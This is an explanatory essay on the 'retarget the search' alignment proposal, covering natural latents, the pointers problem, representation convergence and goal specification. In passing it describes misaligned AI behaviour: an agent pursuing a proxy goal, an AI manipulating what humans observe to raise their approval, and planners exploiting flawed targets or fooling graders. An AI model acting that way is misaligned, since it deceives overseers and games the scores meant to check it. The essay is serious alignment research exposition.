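# Whether an AI's Internal Search Can Be Pointed at Any Goal, or Only at Goals Its Own Concepts Can Express

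## The proposal to retarget a model's search, and three meanings of "target-agnostic"

Retargeting the search is a proposed method of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. John Wentworth, a researcher who works mostly on the theory of abstraction, proposed it in August 2022. The method assumes that a capable AI contains a process that searches for good plans, and that people could find this process and directly set what it searches for. Much of the method's appeal is that the same operation seems to work for any goal. But people must write the goal in concepts the AI already has, and an AI may have a concept for "the top left square of the board" and none for "human flourishing". Researchers therefore disagree about whether the method really works for every goal.

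### What a trained model contains

To build a modern AI system, programmers choose a neural network, which is a program with very many adjustable numbers, and an objective, which is a score such as how well the network predicts the next word of a text. A learning algorithm then changes the numbers little by little to improve the score. The trained model is the network with its final numbers. Because no one writes the model's rules or picks its numbers by hand, researchers try to work out afterwards how it does its job. This research is called interpretability.

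This research has found that networks often build a world model, an internal picture of whatever produces their data. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Yet a simple linear formula applied to the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, recovers the whole board position with more than 99% accuracy.

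Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, gave the term a precise definition. Let W be the world and α the process of observation, a camera for instance, that turns the world into the network's input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns that input into activations. The network contains a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

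φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is in a living room. One can look at the room and mark the robot's position on a floor plan (φ), or run the network halfway on the robot's camera image and read the position off the activations (g). If the two always agree, the floor plan is in the network. Both functions have to be simple, because a complicated enough g could appear to find almost anything. The world model also counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read it straight off the input. Li and his co-authors deliberately cover only the state of the world. A system that plans also needs a model of what its own actions would change, and researchers on planning systems usually mean both when they say "world model".

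An internal concept is a single readable piece of such a picture. The same paper gives the example of a 2017 experiment with a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews, where one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network received only text, so the reviewer's mood is a latent variable, something a model infers but never observes. A model's ontology is the whole set of concepts it uses to describe the world. To check what that neuron stands for, researchers needed people to read reviews and label the sentiment. Li and colleagues concede that some human terms, such as "socially toxic", resist formal definition, so for concepts of this kind the φ side of the equation rests on human judgement. This reliance on judgement matters a good deal when someone proposes to use such a concept as a goal.

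*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a neural network's parameters, and the network it produces may be one too.

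A *general-purpose* search is a more demanding idea. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth defines it as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. He models it on how people solve problems. Within a couple of years, one colleague had to prototype an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas, and managed all three, apparently with the same problem-solving ability. Such a search doesn't have to try every plan. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that free time is scarcer than shops, so they choose a time first and then a nearby shop.

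In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked inside the Qwen-3 language models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and found that some of them represent a word such as "accountant" before they write it, which causes them to write "an" instead of "a". This ability grew with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets. This is real internal planning, but it is far from a search that can be pointed at any goal.

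If a trained model does search for something, its makers face two problems. The first, *inner alignment*, is getting the system to pursue the goal that its training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same score during training, so in a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may navigate skillfully to the red objects instead. The second problem, *outer alignment*, is choosing the right goal to reward. If the designers wanted the agent to leave the building, and some doors open onto cupboards, then they rewarded the wrong goal.

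### Wentworth's proposal

Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search* begins by complaining that researchers kept presenting elaborate training schemes and adding that good interpretability tools would make them work much better. Wentworth argued that with tools that good, one could skip the scheme and align the AI directly.

He needs two assumptions. One is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind learning from the same world arrive at roughly the same concepts, so that the AI ends up with an internal concept for a goal worth giving it. His candidates are human values, corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction or shutdown and not to obstruct it), what the user intends, and human mimicry. The other assumption, which he takes from Hubinger and colleagues, is that the trained system develops a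 general-purpose internal search. Given both, the procedure has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it searches for that concept.

Some readers wondered what step 3 would change, since a planner constantly sets new subgoals. Wentworth replied in the comments that only the outermost search call needs to change. A planner whose goal is to ship books by Christmas still has to run smaller searches for boxes and couriers, and those searches should continue as before, but serve the new goal.

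Wentworth acknowledges weak points in his proposal. He expects Step 1 to be more like *writing* the target in the AI's "internal concept-language" than selecting an existing concept. He thinks people will probably have to repeat the retargeting during training, while the search is still half-formed, and will need experiments to learn which targets a model can express easily. He guesses that user intention and human mimicry are more promising targets than human values. He writes that these details "seem relatively straightforward", but much of the later dispute is about whether they are.

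He worries more about robustness. Somebody still has to pick the right target, and with a superintelligence a slightly wrong one would be "game over". He would like a target chosen so that a system aimed slightly wrong would still let people correct it. The AI's concepts may also change as it learns, and a target written in the old concepts could then stop working.

Wentworth defends the method as "a true reduction of the problem". In his view, most alignment schemes only move the hard part from one opaque component to another. Retargeting removes the inner alignment problem altogether, because developers can set the goal by hand instead of hoping that training instils the right one. Outer alignment and the two assumptions remain, but he thinks this is a simpler problem than the original one.

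Step 1 makes the reduction look less complete. In the red-door example, a researcher who studies the agent only in its training mazes and looks for its concept of "door" could easily find "red thing" instead, since the two activate together there. The search would then faithfully pursue the wrong goal. This is the mistake that inner alignment researchers worry about, but now the person reading the network makes it instead of the learning algorithm. That may well be progress, since a person can run tests with blue doors, but it doesn't remove the difficulty.

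A commenter under the post raised two other objections. First, the assumption that a powerful AI runs a retargetable search is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and may be false. Second, the more elaborate alignment schemes can benefit even from weak interpretability tools. When two AIs debate in front of a human judge, for instance, one can point to suspicious activity inside the other even if nobody understands the whole network. Retargeting only works if the tools are good enough to find both the concept and the search.

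### From choosing a goal to looking for one

In Wentworth's August 2022 post, people decide on a target and then find the concept that corresponds to it. By December, in *The Plan 2022 Update*, he had dropped human values as his primary target in favour of whichever goals prove "naturally expressible" in an AI's internal language. In August, the question of which goals are expressible had been a detail. He now called it an empirical question, and "the main question which determines what we should target".

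*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) reverses the order by choosing the goal from among the model's own concepts. Researchers would first develop enough theory to make interpretability reliable, then read through the concepts inside the AI until they find "a good alignment target", and then point the search at it. Wentworth adds that translating between a network and its makers requires knowing which structures in the network act as its concepts, and researchers cannot just assume that neurons, say, are the natural units. They also need a way to write down the human concept precisely enough to compare the two.

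The target in the 2023 plan doesn't have to match the human concept exactly, so the plan tolerates more error than "game over" suggests. Let U be what people really want and V the target they manage to express, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any plan. Let x be the plan that V ranks highest and y the plan that U ranks highest. Then U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε, so pursuing the imperfect target loses at most 2ε. An approximation is harmless if it holds everywhere. It does damage when it fails in some region that a strong search then finds, as with the proverbial Soviet factory that had to maximise its number of nails and made useless tacks. The target therefore has to stay close to the human concept even in situations nobody had in mind when they wrote it.

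*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) repeats the formula almost word for word and calls it a "median plan" among many possible ones. One reader replied that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them and may come less naturally to an AI. The reader urged Wentworth to think much more concretely about which goal he wants to point the AI at.

### Steering before choosing

There is a case for leaving that question until later. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, argues that most of the alignment problem is pointing powerful cognition "at anything at all". In an earlier essay, he wrote that aiming a highly capable AI is harder than deciding where to aim it. He also called the choice of aim more a technical matter than a moral one, because people can specify a process for working out what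 humans value instead of writing out what goodness is. He considers even that too hard a goal for the first such systems, which he would give simple, limited tasks.

In one respect, this is closer to an objection to retargeting than to support for it. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable…"* (2023), Soares rejects the reading that an AI will come with a "goal slot" into which people can simply insert their own objective. He expects the first artificial minds to be a "spaghetti-code mess" whose eventual aims depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. A superintelligence might later settle into a clean goal, but by then it would not let anyone change it. If he is right, Wentworth's second assumption fails while people could still make use of it. The hard work would be to build a mind with a stable place for a goal, and Soares mentions the problem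 of building an AI that makes as much diamond as possible as a way to get researchers to work on this.

A comment on the essay objects that people can already point powerful cognition at some things well, such as chess, and that the difficulty is pointing it at what we want, such as honest answers to hard questions. Soares's reference to a goal that survives the system's own reflection weakens this objection somewhat, since a chess engine does not reflect on its aims. But the objection still has force, because nobody can define honesty in a few lines of code the way programmers can define checkmate. If expressing the goal is the larger part of the work, practice on goals that are easy to express teaches less than Soares hopes.

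### Three senses of "target-agnostic"

People who call a steering method target-agnostic, meaning that it does not depend on the goal, can have three different things in mind.

"Target-agnostic" may mean that *the procedure is the same for every goal*. A reader searches a library catalogue in the same way whether or not the library owns the book. Wentworth's three steps are target-agnostic in this sense because they are the same for corrigibility as for human values, though step 1 may still find nothing for a given goal.

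They may mean that *every goal can be set equally well*. Imagine a player with the Othello network's internal board and a search to go with it. "Hold the top left corner" is easy to set, because the corner is already there in the activations. "Play a game that spectators will enjoy" is another matter, since a network trained on lists of moves has had little reason to form any concept of a spectator. Wentworth's own caveats deny that his method is target-agnostic in this sense. (A concept is not always enough, either: the shortcuts that make a search fast may suit only its old goal.)

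Or they may mean that *people can choose the goal later and separately*. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, an essay that separates "aimability" from "goalcraft", the study of which goals are best, compares the two to building a car engine and deciding where to drive. An engineer can design a good engine without knowing the destination. Soares's order of work depends on being able to choose the goal this way. Wentworth's plans since 2023 fit this sense badly, because if people have to look through the model's concepts before they settle on a goal, their choice depends partly on the model.

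A method can be target-agnostic in one of these senses and not in another, and different goals raise different problems. Diamonds are easy to describe, but discoveries in physics may show the description to be wrong. A useful assistant must model its user's intentions anyway. Corrigibility may not be a single concept, and non-human minds may not form the concept of human values as we do. For each goal, it matters whether the model has the concept, whether the concept keeps its meaning as the model learns, and whether people can distinguish it from similar concepts.

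## Trees, ghosts and gases: which human concepts have a counterpart in another mind

People state their goals in terms of trees, happiness and other people, which are concepts in human heads. To pursue such a goal, an AI needs something in its own world model that matches these concepts. Any retargeting method faces this difficulty. Wentworth described it in a 2020 post, *The Pointers Problem*, two years before he proposed retargeting. He asked when a match exists and what it would mean for two concepts to match.

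### Goals about things nobody observes

Wentworth models a person as a Bayesian agent, someone who holds probabilities about the world, updates them on evidence, and picks the action with the highest expected utility (utility is a number for how good an outcome is). The person's world model consists of variables linked by cause and effect. A few of these are observed, such as the light reaching the eye, but nearly all the others are latent, meaning not directly observed. People infer a tree from patches of colour, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in the tree from a video of it.

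Write O for what the person observes, X for the latent variables and a for an action. The person picks the action that maximises

E[ u(X) | O, do(a) ]

which is the average of the utility u over everything X might be, given the observations and supposing the person does a. The person never has to compute u for the whole world, only how it changes with their choice, so they can value the happiness of strangers they will never think about.

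The input to u is X, the real state of things, and O is only evidence about X. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be happy, and a forged letter from the friend would not satisfy that wish, even if they never found out it was forged. In a later review of the post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. The customers would be upset if the engraver left their names off, even though they might never find out.

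This matters when an AI tries to learn goals from people's judgements. Suppose the AI shows someone pictures of different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as the others. In a few other worlds, news photographs show mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. It would then have learned to raise the person's *estimate* of u, which it can do by controlling what the person sees.

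Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't solve this, because they would have to foresee the consequences. An action might not even fit into their world model, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Watching how people behave doesn't solve it either, because someone's choices reveal only their estimates, and nothing about how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect.

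The AI should serve the real thing a person values, but that thing may exist only in the person's model. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, there is no real state of that variable for an AI to improve. Trees, by contrast, are a pattern that turns up in many places on Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different world model would have a reason to notice the pattern.

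The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model (if any do), and what "correspond" means. An AI that plans with the human's world model inherits the human's mistakes, but if it plans with its own better model, that model may not contain the inputs to the human's utility function.

One reviewer of the post thought Wentworth had left out the fact that people learn. On the reviewer's account, a person has a sparse core model in which u makes sense, and many detailed hypotheses about the world, each with a rule for translating its states back into the core. Someone can then learn chemistry and still care about trees, because the chemical hypothesis comes with a rule for what counts as a tree. This deals with the wrong-model problem only if the core never changes, and somebody would still have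 to work out what a given person's core contains.

### Having a concept, pointing to it and caring about it

In the comments, one reader argued that plain English is enough to find an AI's counterpart to a human concept. If you state the concept in an English sentence, the counterpart is whatever variable the AI uses to understand that sentence. The reader called the remaining problem, making the AI care about the concept, the motivation problem. You could talk with an alien about happiness until you both understood the word in the same way, and the alien might still not care whether humans were happy.

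Another reader doubted that sharing words means sharing concepts. A person's idea of a fusion power generator includes safety precautions. An AI might have a much deeper concept that includes only what matters for efficient fusion, and use the same phrase for it, much as physicists kept using the word "gravity" after their theory of it changed. A third reader pointed out that "the AI understands what I mean" has two senses. It could mean that the AI's concept picks out the same things in the world as mine, or that the AI predicts very well what I will say and do when the word comes up. Language models are trained to make such predictions, and nobody in the thread had an argument that doing this well gives them the same concepts as ours.

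Wentworth answered that a matching variable inside the AI is no use until people know which variable it is. The first reader replied that what counts as a pointer would then depend on the AI. An alien that obeys every command it understands would need only an English phrase. An alien that learns from rewards would need labelled examples, and one that can acquire human values only through brain surgery would need a surgeon who knows the right cluster of neurons. A fourth kind might need thousands of years of selective breeding. The reader thought that "pointer", used this broadly, was another name for a whole alignment scheme. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that each case includes the same task of specifying the right thing and nothing else. The command has to cover whatever the alien wouldn't guess, the examples must leave no loopholes, and the surgeon must not pick a neighbouring cluster.

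The first reader and Wentworth are both partly right. A method has to secure three separate things: the AI has the concept, people can identify it, and the AI pursues it. Retargeting is the brain-surgery case. If it works, it secures the third in one operation, which is the part the first reader thought was hardest. It does not create the concept or find it. An English phrase for the concept is less helpful for retargeting than for giving the AI orders, because retargeting requires the concept's location inside the AI.

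A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that an AI with a humanlike mind would be more likely to contain human concepts, but that they would be no easier to point at, because finding them can be hard even when they are certainly there. If "good" is a concept that many minds form, so is "looks good but is bad", and a model that predicts people well needs both. Searching the network for whatever activates when humans approve may find a blend of the two, and a search aimed at that blend would conceal any genocide it led to.

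### When a match is guaranteed

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope that an AI will at least have counterparts to human concepts. The usual evidence for it is that children learn a word such as "dog" from a handful of examples. There are astronomically many ways to group objects, so a few examples could not single out the right one unless the child had already grouped dogs together before hearing the word. But as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine stressed, two minds can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal machinery. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) therefore looks for conditions under which one mind can be certain that another has a counterpart to its concept.

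They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with latent variables of their own. Alice doesn't know which latents Bob uses. She can still be sure that her latent Λ is a function of his if it is a *natural latent*, which means that it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Λ accounts for everything that X₁ reveals about X₂.
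- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

To prove this, let M be whatever latent Bob uses. Because M explains the whole connection between the parts, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given M, since each depends on only one part. But both equal Λ, so Λ is independent of itself given M. This is possible only if M leaves no uncertainty about Λ, so anyone who knows M can work out Λ.

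The result survives approximation. Let H stand for uncertainty in bits and I for the information that two variables share. Suppose mediation fails by at most ε_med bits, and each part leaves at most ε_red bits of doubt about Λ. In the style of *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, which replaces the original diagrams with information inequalities, one can write

H(Λ | M) = H(Λ | M, X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | M)
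≤ ε_red + I(X₁; X₂ | M) + I(Λ; X₁ | M, X₂)
≤ ε_red + ε_med + ε_red

so Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of doubt about Alice's.

The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially accounts for whatever connects the two. For Alice's concept to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from either part alone, as the condition requires.

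Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin with an unknown bias that is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Alice thinks of coins as favouring heads or favouring tails, and goes by the majority in the first batch. Bob stores the bias as a number between 0 and 1, and initially treats every value as equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so Bob's number mediates perfectly. Alice's label is almost redundant, since the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips fix the bias to within roughly 0.03 either way, so the label is in real doubt only for a bias between about 0.47 and 0.53. The bias falls in that range 6% of the time, and the label is then uncertain by up to one bit, which gives about 0.06 bits on average. The exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem then implies that Bob's number determines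 Alice's label to within about 0.12 bits.

A coin's exact bias can't be recovered from the concept "favours heads", which doesn't distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Translation is guaranteed both ways when both concepts are natural latents. The bias is nearly one, because each batch of flips gives about the same estimate of it.

A gas meets both conditions. Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities grows, and even a superintelligence starts with some uncertainty. After a short time, the only earlier knowledge that is still useful is of quantities that collisions cannot change, such as the total energy. Either of two well-separated regions of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature, which for a fixed amount of gas amounts to knowing the energy. Given the temperature, the details of one region reveal practically nothing about the other. So any mind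 whose latents explain how the regions are connected, whether human, alien or artificial, must represent the temperature in some form.

A single dog may have three legs, so one dog is a poor guide to dogs in general. But two random groups of a thousand dogs reveal nearly the same general facts about dogs, and a mind that knows those facts can learn little more about one group by studying the other. Wentworth's earlier remark that one tree gives information about other trees is an informal version of the same idea.

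Two collections of ghost stories describe ghosts in fairly similar ways, so learning the concept should help a model predict human writing. But no two parts of the physical world both reveal whether ghosts are happy. "Ghost" may therefore have a counterpart in another mind without corresponding to anything in the world. A search pointed at the concept could change only stories and beliefs.

### The fine print

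The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation may be very complicated. If Bob simply stores X₁, then Alice's concept is a function of what he stores, in the same way that the files on a hard disk determine which of its photographs contain a dog. Li and colleagues set a much stricter standard, under which a simple function must be enough to read the concept. Wentworth and Lorell do give a reason to expect a simpler translation. A natural latent is the smallest variable that fully mediates between the parts, so a mind with limited memory should tend to keep it and drop the rest. Their argument is plausible but informal, and they do not prove it. Wentworth also acknowledges that the theory covers which information a mind should carry but not how the mind represents it, which someone redirecting an AI's search would need to know.

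The assumption that Alice and Bob make the *same* predictions is also hard to relax. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which Alice is nearly certain that a channel copies a million random bits from its input to its output, while Bob is nearly certain that the channel is broken and its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message and Bob's is empty. A later addition to the post proves that one way of constructing latents does carry over between similar minds, but the error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows.

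One reader wondered whether this is a flaw, since a single decisive experiment can rightly lead scientists to redescribe a whole system. That seems correct, and it is a problem for retargeting. People and AIs will agree closely about dogs and coins, but they are most likely to disagree where the AI knows much more than people do, and the guarantee is weakest there.

### Do trained networks converge in practice?

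Whether actual networks share concepts is an empirical question. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge.

A typical test uses photographs with captions. For each photograph, researchers list the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions, using a language model, and count how many items the two lists share. With 1,000 pairs, the lists from unrelated models would overlap by about 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grows as models improve.

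Other tests compare the whole geometry of the two networks at once, and these have proved less reliable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores rise with the number of dimensions in a network even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that photographs got the wrong captions, and counting only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart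 things are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the correction may have caused part of the disappearance. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting the best-matching layer turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend with model size kept its direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They also explain that studies disagree because two models can pass a weak test, such as having the same neighbours, and fail a strong one, such as having the same distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also distinguishes relations from distances, and finds that relations converge globally too, in the tree of shortest links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by the two models' trees join an item to its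 nearest neighbour, so the tree result adds less evidence for global convergence than it seems to.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure, while trained models scored only 0.612. Among the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the early processing of the input and was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Much of the apparent convergence may come from the models' shared architecture. But the measure is one of the global scores that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the result may be evidence against the measure as much as against the convergence hypothesis.

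For retargeting, agreement about neighbours is the more useful kind. If pictures of dogs sit together in one model and captions about dogs do in another, both models group dogs together, whatever the distances are. But agreement about neighbours is weaker for fine distinctions. Another 2026 study found that the overlap between models' neighbours collapses on larger test sets, where an item's ten nearest neighbours are much more alike, and concluded that models share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison. Even on their reading, two models that agree about dogs and bridges may not agree about "good" and "looks good".

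*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models are converging as already overwhelming, but acknowledges that there is no consensus about what they are converging on. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), similar representations don't show that models have found a single underlying reality, since they may partly reflect accidental correlations. The models also learn from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, so they may be converging on the human picture of the world. For anyone who wants to aim an AI at a human goal, that would be better than convergence on reality, but it would offer less reassurance about a system that learns mainly from its own experiments.

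Two gaps in the evidence matter more. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have mostly tested the hypothesis on static images and text and have hardly looked at models that predict the results of actions, the kind a planner needs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, separates convergence on the same algorithms, which has support across many models, from convergence on the same internal encoding. If the encodings differ, researchers who locate a concept in one model will have to look for it again in the next.

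### Which targets the theorem covers

The goal "keep this room at 20 degrees" is about as likely as any to be expressible in an AI's own concepts, because temperature is a standard example of a natural latent. Any piece of a diamond reveals the crystal structure of the rest, so diamonds also roughly meet the conditions for a natural latent, provided that people and the AI still predict the same things about diamonds.

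A network can learn a concept even when the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, the position on an Othello board links the earlier and later moves of a game. The earlier moves determine the position, but the later ones usually don't, so the redundancy condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply. The Othello network learned the position anyway, because it was useful for predicting moves.

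What a user wants is a harder case. The user's request and later complaints both carry information about it, but neither fully determines it, so redundancy holds only loosely. Human mimicry partly avoids the problem. Wentworth made an exception for it in 2020 because a system that only imitates people needs no pointer to their values. He expected it to have other problems, mostly the shortcomings of the humans it imitates.

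The theorem gives no result for corrigibility or human values. To apply it, someone would first have to identify two parts of the world that both reveal the concept, and nobody has done this convincingly. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post by a researcher who is learning the theory, criticizes the theory's worked examples for being nearly always gases, dogs and coins, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. The post proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

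Wentworth accepts that strict redundancy is too demanding even for most everyday concepts. Nobody can recognise a dog from one of its atoms, for example. He would like a condition based on small random samples of an object's parts, but the obvious version doesn't work. A reader of the test-suite post pointed out a different problem with chairs. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats look very different, and we group them together because one person can sit on them. An AI that models people will probably learn this, but from facts about people and not from the physical structure of chairs.

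Honesty may depend even more on who is involved. Another reader noted that people who set ant traps deceive the ants, but hardly anyone would call them dishonest, because people don't see ants as partners in communication. If honesty applies only between rough equals, a far more intelligent AI could share the human concept of honesty exactly and still not think it applies to how it treats humans. Calling something dishonest also implies that it is bad, and the gas example doesn't help with value-laden concepts like this.

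## "At least one living human": spelling out a goal in a model's vocabulary

"Keep at least one human alive" is about as modest a goal as anyone could give a powerful AI. It rules out extinction and little else, since one prisoner in a locked room would satisfy it. It also uses no concept as contested as honesty. But how hard it is to write may still depend on which concepts the AI has.

If the model has a concept that picks out humans, the goal can be stated in a short sentence, "The number of living humans is at least one." If it lacks that concept but has "feathers" and "biped", people have to build the target from these parts. The obvious attempt is "featherless biped", the definition of man ascribed to Plato. Diogenes is said to have answered Plato by bringing a plucked chicken to his school. A planner looking for the cheapest way to keep a featherless biped alive could well choose a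 plucked chicken, because a heated coop costs less to run than a household. The writers could add "and not a chicken", but a plucked turkey would still fit the definition.

Bits give a measure of how much longer the second goal is. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and the length of a description in bits is the number of such choices it takes to single it out from all the others. Suppose the model has a million nameable concepts. This is a reasonable order of magnitude, since a summary in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, identified millions of concepts inside one of them. Twenty yes-or-no choices distinguish about a million things (2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000), so referring to one concept costs about 20 bits. "Biped and not feathered and not chicken" refers to three concepts, which costs 60 bits, and uses four logical words. At 2 bits each,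 these bring the total to 68. (Both versions also need "living" and "at least one", which cost the same either way.)

Every further exception adds 24 bits, 20 for the concept and 4 for "and not". If the model has the concept "bird", one clause covers all roughly 11,000 species. If it doesn't, and the writers have to list the species, the goal grows to about 264,000 bits. The size of the vocabulary matters much less than whether it contains the right word, since a model with ten million concepts would need only 3 more bits per reference.

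### What it takes to check the goal

The people writing the goal don't know the right formula, so they have to test candidates. There are about a million one-concept targets, but about 3 × 10²⁰ descriptions of 68 bits. Suppose they label examples as human or not human and keep only the candidates that agree with every label. Each label rules out at most half of the remaining candidates, so they need at least 20 labels to identify a single concept and at least 68 to identify the formula.

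They need more labels if the examples are chosen at random. A candidate that is wrong about more than 1% of cases has a probability below 0.99ᵐ of agreeing with m random labels. They can be 99% sure that no such candidate among N survives if N × 0.99ᵐ is at most 0.01. That takes about 1,840 labels for the single concept and about 5,150 for the formula.

Labeling five thousand examples is not a lot of work, but the guarantee covers only cases like the ones people sampled. Hardly any random sample of animals includes a live plucked chicken, so the formula could pass every test and still count one as human, which is the flaw Diogenes found.

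The labels can also favour the wrong concept. People make systematic mistakes when they label, such as marking a shop mannequin in a dim photograph as human. A model that predicts people well may have a single concept for "looks human to a person", which takes 20 bits to specify, and no single concept for "human". The shortest description that fits the labels will then be the wrong one, and more labels of the same kind will only add support for it.

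If a model has the concept "human", people have less to check, but they still have to find out what the concept covers. People disagree about whether to count embryos and brain-dead patients, and the model's concept will include or exclude them in a way nobody chose.

### Which errors a search will find

Wentworth's 2023 plan tolerates a target V that stays within ε of the true goal U, because pursuing it loses at most 2ε. Splitting that loss into three parts shows which errors do the damage. Let y be the plan that is really best and x the plan that V ranks highest. Then

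U(y) − U(x) = [U(y) − V(y)] + [V(y) − V(x)] + [V(x) − U(x)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no plan has a higher V than x. So the loss is at most the amount by which V undervalues the best plan plus the amount by which V overvalues the chosen plan. The loss can reach 2ε. For example, if ε is 1, V may be 9 for both a plan worth 10 and a plan worth 8, and the planner may choose the worse one.

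Overvaluing a bad plan is more dangerous than undervaluing a good one, because the planner picks plans for their high V. Undervaluing some good plans does little harm as long as the target values another good plan correctly. "Featherless biped" leaves out people who have lost a leg, but billions of other people can satisfy "at least one living human". For a goal such as "let every human live well", the same omission would do serious harm, because V would then overvalue plans that neglect the people it leaves out.

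Suppose that plans are worth between 0 and 10 and that V is accurate to within 0.1, except for one plan in a billion. Those plans are worthless, but V gives them a score of 100. V is still excellent on average. A planner that considers a thousand random plans has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a bad one, and otherwise its choice is at most 0.2 worse than the best plan it considered. A planner that considers a billion has a 63% chance of finding a bad one, and one that considers ten billion is more than 99.99% certain to. Whenever a planner finds a bad plan, it chooses it, because nothing else scores 100. Making the planner more powerful therefore makes the result worse. Real planners work towards higher scores instead of drawing plans at random, so they may find a bad plan much sooner.

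Wentworth thinks people can sometimes write a definition with no such region. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he describes engineers who want to stop an electronic device from leaking secrets through its radio signal. Requiring zero correlation between the signal and the secret would not be enough. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, yet anyone who receives the signal learns whether the secret is 0, which is 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits. If the engineers instead require zero *mutual information*, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, no adversary can learn anything about the secret from the signal. Wentworth calls a definition this robust a "True Name".

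The example shows that such definitions exist, but this one covers only what it mentions. Even if the mutual information between the secret and the radio signal is zero, the sound of the keyboard could still reveal the secret. Mutual information is also an exact mathematical object, and nobody has a comparable definition of a human being.

### Whether to search for high scores at all

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the mistake comes earlier, in building a system that looks for high-scoring plans. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), he considers systems in which one part proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them. If the proposer's only goal is a high score, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader.

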